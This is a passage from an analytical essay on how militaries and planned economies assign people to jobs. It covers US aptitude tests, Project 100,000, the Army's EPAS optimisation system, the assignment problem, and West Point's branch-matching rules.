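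The general technical composite predicted Marine riflemen's performance much better on some tasks than on others. Their scores correlated 0.51 with cross-country navigation, but only 0.13 with shooting and 0.02 with the use of hand grenades. Unreliable measurement explains some of this difference, since marines who repeated the grenade task often got quite different scores. It does not explain the result for shooting, because shooting scores were about as repeatable as scores for communications tasks, which the composite predicted more than twice as well. The test would therefore look better or worse depending on how much weight the Marine Corps gave to navigation and to marksmanship.

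The same research suggests roughly how well Soviet and Chinese references and marks may have predicted performance. In nine Army jobs, the correlation between supervisors' ratings of soldiers and the soldiers' scores on hands-on tests was only 0.18 to 0.28, even though the supervisors had watched them work. An adviser or Komsomol secretary had not seen the student do the job, and had political reasons to favour some students. Scores on written tests of what soldiers had learned in training were more closely correlated with hands-on scores in most of these jobs, but the correlations ranged from 0.14 for military police to 0.58 for administrative specialists. So marks may have predicted performance well in desk jobs and poorly elsewhere. However, results for young soldiers may not apply to engineers, and supervisors' ratings may also reflect effort and discipline, which a hands-on test does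 not measure.

### Why one score cannot place people

A test can predict performance well in every job and still be useless for deciding who should do which job. Suppose an army needs one mechanic and one clerk and has two recruits, Adams and Brown. A general test score predicts that Adams will perform at 70 in either job and Brown at 50. Total predicted performance is 120 however the army assigns them.

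Now suppose separate composites predict that Adams will score 75 as a mechanic and 65 as a clerk, and that Brown will score 40 as a mechanic and 60 as a clerk. Making Adams the mechanic and Brown the clerk gives a total of 135, while swapping them gives 105. Although Adams is predicted to do better at both jobs, the best assignment depends on the difference between each person's two predictions, which a single score per person does not show.

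A general ability score can still help if ability matters more in some jobs than in others. An army gains by putting its highest scorers into intelligence analysis rather than the kitchen. But it cannot use the score to decide which of two jobs to give a recruit if the jobs are equally demanding in different ways.

The ASVAB gives the services some of the information they need, but less than the number of composites suggests. The National Research Council found that the ten subtests of the 1980s measured four broad abilities: verbal, quantitative, technical and perceptual speed. People who were good at one tended to be good at the others. The composites also overlap, since arithmetic reasoning and the verbal score each count towards three of the Air Force's four. A recruit with a high mechanical score will therefore often have a high administrative score too.

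Researchers must measure performance in many jobs to show that a composite identifies people who suit one job better than another. Campbell, McCloy and colleagues (2007) report in *U.S. Army Classification Research Panel* that the Army had struggled to collect enough of this information since the late 1980s. They recommended studying at least one job in each of 20 to 30 job groups and estimating the results for the other jobs. Even the Army, which had tested its people most thoroughly, knew more about who would make a good soldier than about which job each soldier would do best.

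### Project 100,000

In October 1966 the Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, lowered the entry standards. He believed that the tests underestimated men from poor families and that military training would lift them out of poverty. His programme, Project 100,000, had brought in 341,127 men by the end of 1971. Of these, 91 per cent entered under the lower test standards and the rest under lower medical standards. Of the men who entered under the test standards, 62 per cent had scored between the 10th and 15th percentiles. The median recruit read at the level of an 11- or 12-year-old.

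Many officers opposed the project, and in 1967 the Pentagon gave each service a quota. Dawson (1994), in *The Impact of Project 100,000 on the Marine Corps*, puts the Marines' share at about 38,000 men and describes their vigorous objections. Warne (2026), in *Reassessing Project 100,000*, reviews the research and compares the project's men with other servicemen of the time:

| Outcome | Project 100,000 | Comparison group |
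|---|---|---|
| Passed basic training | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| Passed training for a job | 90% | 96% |
| Minor punishment within about two years | 13.4% | 8.2% |
| Court martial within about two years | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Reached the fourth or fifth enlisted rank in 19 to 24 months | 66.7% | 81.6% |

The project's men did worse on every measure, but most of them did what the services required. The services usually gave them simple jobs, which probably narrowed the gap. When the Navy picked 30 of the more able men to learn to repair airframes, more than 85 per cent had to repeat each of the last two courses, and six failed the final one despite extra teaching, compared with a normal failure rate of 1.2 per cent. Yet these 30 were not clearly worse than other trainees at practical tasks such as metalworking, which trainees reached only after a good deal of abstract study.

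The best evidence on performance comes from an Army study of tank crewmen, repairmen, supply specialists and cooks. Low-scoring men (Category IV) started out worse at the practical tasks in all four jobs. Tank crewmen and cooks in this group had caught up by the time they had five or more years' experience, but repairmen and supply specialists never did. In all four jobs, the low scorers continued to know less about the work. Supervisors nevertheless rated most of the men as satisfactory.

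Critics accused McNamara of sending poor and black men to die in place of the middle class. Black recruits made up 36.7 per cent of the project's men, against about 11 per cent of the population. The evidence on deaths is poor. A widely repeated figure of 5,478 deaths comes from an unnamed insider and cannot be verified. In one comparison of Marines, 4.8 per cent of the project's men died, against 4.2 per cent of others, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the project's men probably never went to Vietnam, but 80 per cent of those in the Marines went into combat jobs, so the risk depended heavily on which service took them.

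Researchers also disagree about whether the project helped its recruits. In a 1974 study, veterans from the lowest eligible group earned 7.5 to 12.8 per cent more at the age of 24 than similar men who had not served. But a follow-up in 1986–87 found that 16 per cent of the project's veterans were unemployed, against 3 per cent of non-veterans, and that those in full-time work earned 28 per cent less per hour. The follow-up cannot show that military service caused these differences, because the two groups may have differed in other ways. Half of the veterans thought service had helped them, and about 14 per cent thought it had harmed them.

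In 1990 a Pentagon official responsible for recruitment policy concluded from the later study that people with low aptitude would always be at a disadvantage. *Scraping the Barrel*, a message to a mailing list of reading researchers, quotes this conclusion and disputes it. Warne called the project a "spectacular failure" in 2020 but now considers its results mixed.

That seems right. McNamara was wrong to think that the services could learn little about these men from their scores, and a few weeks of remedial lessons did not make them skilled technicians. But the old cut-off had excluded many men who could do useful work. The figures are somewhat less certain because Navy and Air Force recruiters allegedly filled their quotas by coaching brighter men to fail the test.

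### The scoring error of 1976 to 1980

Four years after the project ended, the services unknowingly began to admit even more low scorers. When they adopted the ASVAB as their common entrance test in January 1976, they used a faulty formula to convert raw marks into percentiles. Applicants near the bottom got scores that were too high, so a man who belonged in Category IV could appear to be in Category III. Analysts suspected a problem early and adjusted the scale, but they did not fully correct it until 1980.

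The National Research Council reports that closer to 50 per cent of those who enlisted in these years were in Category IV, rather than the 20 per cent the services had believed. The 50 per cent figure probably describes the Army, where the corrected share in 1979 was 46 per cent. The Council says that about 250,000 recruits fell below the minimum standards, while Warne gives 423,590, apparently counting everyone in Categories IV and V whom the services had admitted in error. At roughly 300,000 recruits a year, Warne's figure would be about 30 per cent of the total intake.

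According to CNA, Congress responded by limiting Category IV to 20 per cent of recruits. It also wanted to know how the men admitted by mistake had performed. The Pentagon could not give a good answer, because nobody had firmly established how test scores related to performance on the job. That embarrassment led the services to begin their hands-on tests.

After a decade's work, the services had shown that the ASVAB was a reasonably valid predictor of performance in entry-level jobs. On average, then, the men admitted in error would have performed worse than the people the services thought they were getting. But the researchers had designed the tests to rank soldiers against each other, so they could show that one mechanic was better than another but not whether either was good enough. The National Research Council's committee objected to this design because Congress had wanted to know how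 high the entry standard needed to be. Warne thinks the damage could have been worse without Project 100,000, which had led the services to simplify their manuals and make training more practical.

A new dispute arose in 2025 over how to count low-scoring recruits. The law now limits Category IV recruits to 4 per cent of a service's total, unless the Defense Secretary approves more. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *The DoD's Calculation and Reporting of Future Servicemember Preparatory Course Graduates* (2025) found that 2,763 of the Navy's 24,388 recruits in the first half of the fiscal year, or 11.3 per cent, had enlisted with Category IV scores. The Navy had reported 7.2 per cent because, following Pentagon guidance, it left out recruits who raised their scores in a three-week course after enlisting. The Pentagon rejected the finding and argued that the law does not require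 it to use a recruit's first score.

The legal argument doesn't settle whether the old or the new score is the more valid one to use. The new score is the right one only if three weeks of lessons make a recruit better at learning a job, and not just better at the test. The Navy could find out by following both groups through their first enlistment.

### Motivation and the willingness to stay

The hands-on tests measured what soldiers could do with an examiner watching, which the services called "can-do" performance. They did not measure "will-do" performance, such as effort and discipline on an ordinary day. The ASVAB does not measure motivation either, though its scores are somewhat related to who stays. 19FortyFive's *The U.S. Army and U.S. Navy Miscalculated Number of Low-Scoring Recruits*, a commentary on the Inspector General's findings, cites Navy data in which 11.4 per cent of low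 scorers dropped out of boot camp, against less than 6.5 per cent of high scorers. Even so, almost 89 per cent of the low scorers finished.

In the 1980s the Army added experimental questionnaires on temperament, background and interests, hoping they would predict discipline, leadership and early departures. But applicants can guess which answers look good on such questionnaires. To counter this, the personality test that the Army began giving applicants in 2009, the Tailored Adaptive Personality Assessment System (TAPAS), makes them choose between statements that seem about equally flattering.

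Researchers also need accurate records of what happened to the people they test. Campbell and colleagues warned that the Army's data on who left and why could be highly inaccurate. Leaving because of an injury has little to do with motivation, while a soldier who leaves out of boredom may have been in the wrong job. If the records do not distinguish the two, even a good test of motivation will seem to predict badly. The panel suggested better coding of the reasons for leaving, or exit surveys.

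The services could also learn from people's job preferences. Bailey (2021), in *Marine Corps Military Occupational Specialty (MOS) Assignments*, compared Marine officers' careers with how highly they had ranked the occupation they received. Those who got a job they preferred performed modestly better. Stronger officers may have had a better chance of getting what they asked for, so this does not prove that getting the preferred job improved performance. Bailey did not find that these officers stayed in the Marine Corps longer.

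## How people were matched to posts

Soviet commissions and Chinese universities could consider a whole class of graduates and the full list of posts together when deciding who would go where. The US Army finds a job for each applicant on the day they come in, without knowing who will come in the next day.

### The Soviet commission

In the 1930s the people's commissariat that ran a school assigned its graduates by name. It had to send the list of appointments to the government and the Party's Central Committee at least a month before the students graduated. Some schools kept placing their own graduates until the government stopped them in 1938, according to Skachkova. From that year the commissariats also had to tell students six months ahead where they would work, in what post and for what pay, and the final project and practical training had to relate to that work. This rule was sensible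 because it let students prepare for their jobs, even if nobody had taken much care in choosing them.

From 1948 commissions made the assignments, and the ministry that ran each school approved the commission's members. According to Grossman, under the 1968 rules the head of the school chaired the commission, and the deputy came from the ministry or industry for which the school mainly trained people. The Party, the Komsomol and other political organisations sent representatives. Deans, who knew the students, and people from local enterprises, who knew the jobs, could attend only if the commission let them.

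The commission had to finish four months before graduation, so it could not take final examinations into account. It called students in one at a time. At many institutes they went in order of average mark, sometimes adjusted for Komsomol work, starting with the highest, and the last student took whatever post was left. This gave students a reason to work for good marks.

Family circumstances also limited the commission. Besides letting a few graduates look for work on their own, it had to reserve posts in particular places for others, which left fewer for everyone else. Under rules issued in 1980, couples who graduated together were to get work in the same town or district, and a husband or wife who graduated later was to follow the first. Pregnant women and mothers of babies under a year old could ask for work where their families lived, as could graduates with a disabled parent and no other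 relative at home who was able to work. If an enterprise had paid a student's grant, the student went back to that enterprise.

None of these rules helped a commission decide which of two chemists would do better in which of two laboratories.

### The Chinese list

If thirty students were graduating in organic chemistry at a Chinese university, the list of posts sent to the university would include about thirty for them, and staff assigned a student to each. The class adviser usually played a large part in this, and department and Party officials approved the result. Students did not go before a commission, and many learned where they were going only when the department announced it. They then received a dispatch certificate, which they needed to move their household registration.

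There were about as many posts as students, so nobody could get a better post unless somebody else got a worse one. All thirty chemistry students had taken much the same courses, and the adviser knew little about the work units. The adviser could see that one post was in Beijing and another in Gansu, a poor province in the north-west, but not which student would do better work in either, so the question became who deserved Beijing. Because the assignment had no end date, a student who lost out might never get another chance.

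### Booking a job in the US Army

The Army placed recruits through a reservation system called REQUEST, the Recruit Quota System. *Design Considerations for the Enlisted Personnel Allocation System (EPAS)* (McWhite and Greenston, 1997) compares it to an airline or hotel booking system. After the aptitude tests and medical examination, the applicant met a counsellor, who entered the applicant's possible start dates. The program looked for jobs that the applicant qualified for and that had a training class in that period, and displayed up to 25 of them, five to a screen. An applicant who accepted one could wait up to a year before reporting.

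McWhite and Greenston give the example of an applicant named Todd Beal, who wants to join after his sister's wedding on 15 April. The first two screens show him only jobs that the Army is keen to fill. By then he has decided to become a military policeman, but no class for that job starts within his dates. The counsellor tries earlier dates, and Beal accepts a start on 7 April, before the wedding. The Army's needs determine which jobs he sees first, but he chooses the job he wants, and his test scores only have to be high enough to qualify him for it.

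REQUEST ranked jobs by a weighted score, with a tenth of the weight on the applicant's qualifications (Konieczny, Brown and colleagues, 1990, *Enlisted Personnel Allocation System*). But the program used the same scale for almost every job, so a high scorer got the same bonus for nearly all of them, and their order did not change. The researchers ran two men through the system, one at the 88th percentile on the AFQT and the other at the 60th, and got nearly identical lists, both with cannon crew at the top. By March 1996 the job's priority alone had 97 per cent of the weight.

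The program also did not account for future applicants, so it could not hold a place in an electronics course for a better candidate who might arrive the next week. It searched only for classes within a few weeks of the chosen date, so counsellors learned to shift the date until the jobs they knew were short of people appeared on the screen. Konieczny and colleagues nevertheless thought REQUEST did an excellent job of filling the Army's immediate training places, which was what its managers mainly wanted.

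### The assignment problem

Suppose there are as many posts as people. Let v(i,j) be the value of having person i in post j, and let x(i,j) be 1 if person i gets post j and 0 if not. The assignment problem is to choose the x's so as to

maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ v(i,j) x(i,j)

subject to Σⱼ x(i,j) = 1 for every person i and Σᵢ x(i,j) = 1 for every post j.

The two conditions give each person exactly one post and each post exactly one person.

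The problem came out of military personnel research. During the Second World War, psychologists in the US Army Air Forces had to divide aircrew among pilots, navigators and bombardiers, and several of them later tried to work out the theory behind this work. Greenston, Mower and colleagues (2001), in *Development of a Personal Computer-Based Enlisted Personnel Allocation System (PC-EPAS)*, credit Hubert Brogden, a chief scientist of the Army's research institute, with laying the foundations from 1946. Robert Thorndike, who had worked on the aircrew programme, pointed out in 1950 that ten men and ten jobs can be paired in more than three and a half million ways. He was responding to a mathematician who had dismissed the problem on the grounds that the number of possible assignments was finite, so one had only to try them all. In 1955 the American mathematician Harold Kuhn published a practical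 method that finds the best assignment without trying every one.

The Army could not wait for this, so in 1950 it sorted its jobs into nine groups and set a composite score for each group and a minimum score for each job. Each composite was a simple sum of a few test scores because clerks had to match people to jobs by hand. Half a century later, Greenston and colleagues considered the procedure essentially unchanged.

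A small example shows how much the method of matching can matter. An army has three jobs to fill and three recruits, with these predicted scores:

| Recruit | Mechanic | Radio operator | Clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| B | 85 | 60 | 50 |
| C | 75 | 70 | 40 |

If they arrive in alphabetical order and each takes the job he or she would do best among those left, A becomes the mechanic, B the radio operator and C the clerk. The total is 90 + 60 + 40 = 190. There are six possible assignments:

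| Mechanic | Radio operator | Clerk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | 190 |
| A | C | B | 210 |
| B | A | C | 205 |
| B | C | A | 225 |
| C | A | B | 205 |
| C | B | A | 205 |

Placing the recruits in order of arrival gives the worst result of the six. Drawing lots would give about 207 on average. A Soviet commission that called students in order of merit would have done no better than order of arrival if each had taken the job he or she did best, because A is the best of the three at everything and would have been called first.

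The best assignment makes A the clerk, even though A is the best mechanic. A scores only 20 points lower as a clerk than as a mechanic, while B and C would each score 35 points lower.

One can check this answer without going through all six assignments by lowering the scores for the jobs that people do well. If each recruit loses 25 points as a mechanic, 15 as a radio operator and none as a clerk, A has 65, 65 and 70 and does best as a clerk. B has 60, 45 and 50 and does best as a mechanic. C has 50, 55 and 40 and does best as a radio operator. The deductions lower every possible total by the same 40 points, so they cannot change which assignment is best. Since each recruit now has the job with their own highest score, no other assignment can beat this one. Kuhn's method in effect searches for such a set of deductions. It works just as well for thousands of people, when there are too many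 combinations to try them all.

### The Enlisted Personnel Allocation System

The scoring error of 1976 to 1980 prompted the Army to try to bring this mathematics into REQUEST. It started one research project to improve its measures of aptitude and performance (Project A) and another to make better use of them (Project B). Project B began in September 1982 and produced the Enlisted Personnel Allocation System (EPAS). EPAS was designed to raise the predicted performance of a whole year's recruits while filling the training classes and following the Army's rules on who was eligible for each job.

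The main difficulty was that recruits did not arrive together. McWhite and Greenston note that if people would enlist without the promise of a particular job, the Army could wait until they were in basic training and then assign them all at once. But volunteers were promised a job in their contracts, so the Army had to offer each of them one before it knew who else would come. The designers of EPAS dealt with this by forecasting who else would apply.

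EPAS divided the recruits the Army forecast for the next twelve months into groups of the same sex and level of schooling with similar test scores. The 1990 version had 81 groups, and a later version for personal computers had 150. It also grouped the jobs, into 58 clusters and later 65. Then it calculated how many people from each group, signing up in each month, should go into each cluster of jobs and when they should start. It maximised the same sum as in the assignment problem, but with numbers of people in place of the ones and zeros. The later version had to calculate about 200,000 of these numbers.

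EPAS measured the value of putting a group into a job by the group's average composite score for that job. The designers also let the Army choose a different aim, such as minimizing the number of people who left before the end of their first term. Whatever the aim, the solution had to satisfy about 3,000 constraints. Every recruit in the forecast had to get a place, no class could take more people than it had seats, and enough people had to start training each month. A group could enter a job only if its average score reached the minimum, and the Army at the time barred women from combat jobs. It also limited how many low scorers each job could take and how long a recruit could wait.

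The solution assigned groups to jobs, but a counsellor needed a list of jobs for one person, who might refuse the first. EPAS therefore ranked the other jobs for each group by the estimated fall in the total if someone from the group took them instead. In the three-recruit example, A's list would start with clerk, followed by mechanic and radio operator, which are both 5 points worse after the charges. The real loss would be more than 5 points in a problem that small. If A became the mechanic, B would have to move too, and the best possible total would drop by 15. With thousands of recruits, moving one affects the others very little, so the ranking is much more reliable.

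When an applicant came in, the program would find the group whose scores were closest to the applicant's. It would then reorder the REQUEST list, putting the jobs that EPAS also recommended first, in EPAS's order, and the rest below. The Army would rerun the whole calculation every week to account for places already taken. The counsellor would use the same screens as before.

Konieczny and colleagues tested the idea on people who had enlisted in 1986. Recruits had an average composite score of 108.5 in the jobs they actually took. If the Army had assigned them at random to jobs they qualified for, the average would have been 106.7. With EPAS, it was 111.3. If every recruit had gone into the type of work he or she was best at, regardless of vacancies, it would have been 114.4. EPAS achieved about 60 per cent of the possible improvement over chance, while the existing system had achieved less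 than a quarter. They calculated that without EPAS, the Army would have needed nearly 30,000 more recruits from the upper half of the AFQT scale to get the same benefit.

Greenston and colleagues later simulated 79,372 applicants from 1997, using more realistic rules. Since they could not know which job an applicant would accept, they tried three assumptions:

| Job that each applicant accepts | Average score, imitation of REQUEST | Average score, EPAS | Year's training places filled, imitation of REQUEST | Year's training places filled, EPAS |
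|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first on the list | 106.9 | 110.8 | 94% | 87% |
| One of the first 5, at random | 107.0 | 110.6 | 96% | 84% |
| One of the first 25, at random | 107.0 | 110.0 | 94% | 76% |

They estimated that getting the same improvement by attracting better recruits would cost the Army $159 million to $272 million a year. Developing EPAS would cost at most $600,000 in its first year.

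These estimates are probably too high. The 1997 recruits averaged 108.5 in the jobs they actually took, so real counsellors and applicants had done better than the simulated REQUEST. Against that figure, the gain from EPAS shrinks from 3.0–3.9 points to 1.5–2.3, although the two groups of people were not quite the same. EPAS also left more training places empty, and the dollar estimate does not seem to account for them.

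A higher score also does not necessarily mean better work. The composites have a standard deviation of 20 points, so even a gain of 3.9 is a fifth of a standard deviation. If scores correlate 0.5 with performance, performance would rise by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Greenston and colleagues reported that Project A had found only a "tenuous" relationship between the composites of the time and soldiers' performance, but a stronger one for the separate tests that made up the composites. They planned to use better predictions in the next version.

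### Why the Army hesitated

EPAS spent a long time in testing. Konieczny and colleagues list a field test of the prototype in the project's seventh year but report no results from it. In 1998 the Army's director of military personnel management recommended a field test of the new version, and the Army scheduled it for 2001 to 2003. There is little sign that EPAS went into regular use afterwards.

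The Army's Recruiting Command objected that it could fill the combat jobs only if they appeared at the top of the screen for virtually every male applicant. Greenston and colleagues doubted this because counsellors were good salesmen and could offer bonuses. But they admitted that their simulated applicants, unlike real ones, had no distaste for combat jobs.

The Recruiting Command also steered people itself, by opening and closing jobs to different kinds of applicant according to how fast the classes were filling. If a job already had more than its share of high scorers, the system might refuse the next one, even if EPAS had recommended that person for it. To benefit from EPAS, recruiters would have had to relax some of these controls and trust a forecast. That was a lot to ask of people with monthly quotas. They would hear about an empty class at once, but the benefit of a slightly better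 radio operator would appear years later in someone else's unit, and might not be noticed. This seems the most likely reason why such a cheap system made so little progress.

*Advanced Accessioning System* (Ingerick, 2019) describes a later, more modest Air Force tool, a prototype built as an Excel workbook. It scores each job by how urgently the Air Force needs to fill it and by how closely the recruit resembles people who have succeeded in it, then ranks the jobs for that recruit. Like REQUEST, it handles one person at a time, so it does not solve the assignment problem. But Ingerick suggests that the Air Force could promise recruits a group of related careers instead of a single job, which would leave it some freedom to match them later, when it knew who had joined.

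Belgium has used the full method for its non-commissioned officers since 1995. It can do so because it considers a pool of applicants together. The program scores every applicant for every job, based on test results, relevant training and the applicant's preferences, then finds the assignment with the highest total score.

### How much there is to gain

Psychologists disagree about whether any of this is worth much. Assigning people by the differences between their own predicted scores in different jobs, as in the three-recruit example, is called differential classification. Brogden, its leading early advocate, showed in 1959 that the gain over random assignment depends on three things. In a simplified case where all jobs are equally large and equally predictable, it is

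gain = R × √(1 − r) × f(m)

in standard deviations of performance. R is the validity coefficient. The letter r stands for the correlation between a person's predictions for different jobs, and f(m) is the average of the highest of m random draws from a normal distribution, where m is the number of jobs.

With nine jobs, f(m) is about 1.49. If R is 0.5 and the predictions for different jobs are uncorrelated, the gain is 0.74 standard deviations, which is very large. In practice the predictions are highly correlated, but the gain falls more slowly than one might expect. It is still 0.33 standard deviations when their correlation, r, is 0.8, and 0.17 when r is 0.95.

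Other psychologists think that test scores predict performance mostly because they measure general ability. Malcolm Ree and James Earles, who worked for the US Air Force, compared test scores with training grades in 82 Air Force jobs. They reported in 1991 that general ability predicted the grades well, and that adding specific abilities improved the correlation by only about 0.02 on average.

Joseph Zeidner and Cecil Johnson, who continued Brogden's work at George Washington University, thought this was the wrong standard. The specific abilities may add little to the prediction for any one job but still contain nearly all the information about which job suits a person.

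They were right about the logic, but that didn't establish how large the gain would be. The 1986 recruits would have scored 7.7 points more in the work they were best at than in jobs chosen at random. By Brogden's formula, that gap implies a correlation of roughly 0.93 between the composites. Ree and Earles could cite this as evidence that the composites mostly measured the same thing. Brogden's followers could reply that some gain remained, and that a computer could achieve it at almost no cost.

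Belgian Defense's *Improving Military Recruit Quality Through Smart Classification Technology* (2002) provides some evidence from outside the US Army. The researchers reassigned people whom three other armed forces had already placed. With US Air Force data from 1996, the average score on the relevant composite rose by 4 to 15 points, depending on the type of job. But these data did not include preferences, so the researchers had to assume that everyone was equally interested in all 146 jobs.

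The researchers did have people's preferences for 162 posts in the Portuguese air force and 615 in the Spanish forces, and the improvement in the average score was not statistically significant in either case. In Spain, however, the method left 26 people instead of 45 in a job outside their first two choices. When the researchers opened all 478 of the Portuguese vacancies, the method placed 197 applicants, compared with the air force's 162, at a slightly lower average score. These samples were small, and the Portuguese entry standards, which the researchers had to infer from the people already accepted, left little room for change. Still, the largest gains came from the data in which nobody could refuse a job.

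A gain of a tenth of a standard deviation is hard to see in any one soldier, but for an army that takes in tens of thousands of people a year, it is probably worth a few hundred thousand dollars of computing, provided the training classes still fill. The evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

### What the commissions could not calculate

The quality of an optimal assignment depends on the accuracy of the scores used to compute it. Suppose B is scored at 85 as a mechanic but will actually perform at 65. The assignment with a predicted total of 225 then yields 205, and the army would have done better to make A the mechanic, C the radio operator and B the clerk, for a total of 210. Such errors do not cancel out, because a method that maximizes predicted scores tends to select overestimates. A simulation cannot detect this if it evaluates an assignment with the same scores used to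 make it, as the tests of EPAS did.

The Soviet Union had the mathematics for matching people to posts. Leonid Kantorovich, a mathematician in Leningrad, published methods for problems of this kind in 1939 and later shared a Nobel prize for such work. Soviet commissions also had an advantage over the US Army's counsellors, because they could consider all the students and all the posts on the same day and few students could refuse. A Chinese department had the same advantage.

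The officials had no values for each student in each job to enter into the formula. An average mark, like a general test score, is the same whatever job the student takes, so the formula gives no basis for preferring one assignment to another. Officials then choose by whatever else they care about, such as marriage, politics or who asked first.

Planners could have improved on this a little by sending the best students to the posts where ability mattered most. China's ranking of requests did something similar for work units, but not for individual students. The Soviet practice of calling the best students first may have had the opposite effect, because it let them take the posts in the most pleasant places to live.

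To fill in the whole table, the planners would have had to follow thousands of graduates into their jobs and compare their performance with what their teachers had known about them. The American services needed a decade to do this for about 30 jobs, most of them much simpler than an engineer's. The Russian republic's placement computers presumably had no such figures, so they could produce the list sooner but not improve it.

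## Asking for preferences, and why people misreported them

Planners who cannot predict how well each person would do in each job can still ask people which jobs they want, and the answers seem to be useful. *An Experimental Evaluation of Deferred Acceptance* (Davis, Greenberg and Jones, 2023) found that US Army officers who got a job high on their list tended to perform better than those who got one low on it or not on it at all. Bailey had found the same pattern among Marine officers. The Army officers who got a preferred job also tended to stay longer, though getting that job may not have been the cause.

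But people who know how an authority will use their answers can often do better by giving false ones. Suppose an army has one radio job and one clerk's job. It asks two recruits to score both jobs out of 100 and picks the assignment with the highest total. Ann honestly gives the radio job 80 and the clerk's job 60, while Ben gives them 80 and 50. The army makes Ben the radio operator, for a total of 140 instead of 130. If Ann falsely scores the clerk's job 0, she gets the radio job. A system that counts preferences towards the value of an assignment, as Belgium's does, may reward such exaggeration.

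Economists call a procedure strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting preferences, whatever the others report. The US Army used such a procedure to assign West Point cadets to their branches, dropped it in 2006 and did not adopt another until the class of 2021. Greenberg, Pathak and Sönmez (2024) give the fullest account in *Redesigning the US Army's Branching Process*. All three helped design the latest version, so they are not neutral about its merits, but they had the Army's records of what cadets asked for and received.

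### Choosing in order of merit

West Point ranks its cadets on their academic, military and physical performance, and it has had a formal order of merit since 1818. Until the late 1970s the graduating class gathered in an auditorium, an officer called out the names in that order, and each cadet chose a branch that still had room. From the 1980s cadets handed in ranked lists of branches instead, and a board worked down the order of merit, giving each cadet their highest-ranked branch that still had room.

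A cadet cannot gain by lying under this procedure. The branches still open when her turn comes depend only on the choices of those ranked above her, so an honest list gets her the open branch she most prefers. If she puts a less popular branch first because she fears missing her favourite, she may be assigned to it while her favourite still has room.

Like the Soviet practice of calling students in order of their marks, the procedure also rewards effort. In an experiment that Davis and colleagues cite, property tax inspectors became much more productive when their performance determined the order in which they chose postings.

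Its weakness is that it counts only one kind of merit. A low-ranked cadet with an engineering degree who hopes to become an engineer officer chooses after a high-ranked cadet who studied history, and the Engineer branch has no say. The lowest-ranked cadets get whatever branches are left, and they may leave the Army when their required service ends. The Army later changed the system to try to improve retention first, and then the use of talent.

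### Priority for longer service

The Army was losing too many junior officers by the early 2000s. Starting with the class of 2006, it let West Point cadets improve their chances of getting the branch they wanted by offering to serve eight years instead of five. The first 75 per cent of each branch's places still went by order of merit, but cadets who had offered the extra years had priority for the last 25 per cent. Supporters of the old system objected that low-ranked cadets could now "buy" a branch ahead of higher-ranked ones.

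Suppose six cadets want a branch with four places, one of which is open to this priority, and only the fourth-ranked cadet volunteers. The top three take the ordinary places, she takes the last one, and the Army requires her to serve the three extra years. If she had hidden her willingness to serve longer, she would have got the same place for five years, because nobody ranked below her had volunteered for priority.

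But she could not safely keep quiet without knowing what the fifth and sixth cadets would do, because she would lose the place if either of them volunteered. Suppose the branch is worth 10 to her with five years' service and 8 with eight years', and missing it is worth 0. Volunteering gives her a certain 8. Keeping quiet gives her 10 if nobody below her volunteers and 0 otherwise, so she should do it only if she thinks the chance of a rival volunteering is under 20 per cent. The procedure was meant to find out who would serve longer, but it had partly become a test of how well cadets could guess what their classmates would do.

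The form also gave cadets no way to show how they weighed branch against length of service, which the Army needed to know. Cadets ranked the branches and separately ticked those for which they would serve longer. A cadet might want aviation most but prefer five years in the infantry to eight in aviation. If she ticked aviation, she could end up with eight years there even though the infantry would have taken her for five.

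Tayfun Sönmez and Tobias Switzer pointed out these faults in 2013 and proposed a replacement, which the Army turned down. Greenberg, Pathak and Sönmez explain why in *Mechanism Design meets Priority Design* (2021), an earlier version of their paper. Needless charges were fairly rare, affecting about 22 cadets a year in the classes of 2014 to 2019, and the Army could cancel them by hand. The Army could not see the more serious cases, in which a cadet ended up in the wrong branch, because nobody had asked cadets to compare a longer term in one branch with a shorter term in another. So it did not want to make the form more complicated to fix them.

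### The version of 2020

The Army then tried to give the branches a say in which cadets they received. Under talent-based branching, which it had been testing since 2012, each branch rated cadets as high, medium or low. These ratings first counted for the class of 2020, when each branch ranked cadets by rating and used order of merit only to rank those with the same rating. Offering to serve longer moved a cadet ahead of others with the same rating, but not ahead of anyone with a higher one.

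On a tight deadline, the Army adapted deferred acceptance, a method American hospitals use to match new doctors to training posts. A computer treats each cadet as applying to the first branch on her list. Each branch provisionally holds its best applicants, up to the number of its places, and rejects the rest, who then apply to the next branch on their lists. A branch can drop someone it is holding if a better applicant turns up. When the rejections stop, the provisional places become final.

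With fixed priorities, this method is strategy-proof for the applicants. But the Army let the offer of longer service change a cadet's priority for every place in a branch, not just the last quarter. It also decided who would owe the extra years only after it had filled the branches. It started with the lowest-ranked volunteer in each branch and worked upwards until it had assigned the extra years to a quarter of the branch or run out of volunteers.

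The effect is easiest to see if the fourth and fifth cadets in the example both volunteer, and all six have the same rating:

| Cadet's rank | Volunteered | Result under the 2006 rules | Result under the 2020 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Place, 5 years | Place, 5 years |
| 2 | No | Place, 5 years | Place, 5 years |
| 3 | No | Place, 5 years | No place |
| 4 | Yes | Place, 8 years | Place, 5 years |
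| 5 | Yes | No place | Place, 8 years |
| 6 | No | No place | No place |

Under the 2020 rules, the two volunteers move to the front, which pushes out the third cadet. The Army can require extra service from only one of the four cadets who get places, and it chooses the fifth because she ranks lowest. The fourth cadet got ahead of the third by offering to serve longer, but she serves no longer than the third would have. The Army cannot fix this by waiving anyone's extra service, because the third cadet is now in another branch.

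The third cadet could have protected herself by volunteering too. But if the fourth and fifth cadets did not volunteer, the Army would have required extra service from her for a place she would have received anyway. Under the 2020 rules even a cadet near the top had to guess what the others would do, whereas the top three faced no such risk under the 2006 rules.

This probably explains much of the rise in cadets owing extra service needlessly. Under the older rules, cadets who earned one of the first 75 per cent of a branch's places never owed extra service for it. Under the new rules they could, if too few people below them had volunteered to serve longer. This was clear in the engineers, where most of the volunteers had a high rating and a trial run suggested that there would be room for cadets with a medium one. The volunteers did not need to offer extra service to get a place, but were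 likely to owe three more years.

Among the 1,089 cadets in the class of 2020, Greenberg and colleagues counted 85 who faced a needless charge, nearly four times the earlier average of 22. Cases in which a cadet visibly did worse than someone with lower priority for the same branch rose from about 20 a year to 75. Eighteen cadets were involved in cases like that of the fourth cadet in the table, which could not happen under the older rules. These counts cover only failures that appear in the records, which do not show how many cadets guessed correctly and hid what they wanted.

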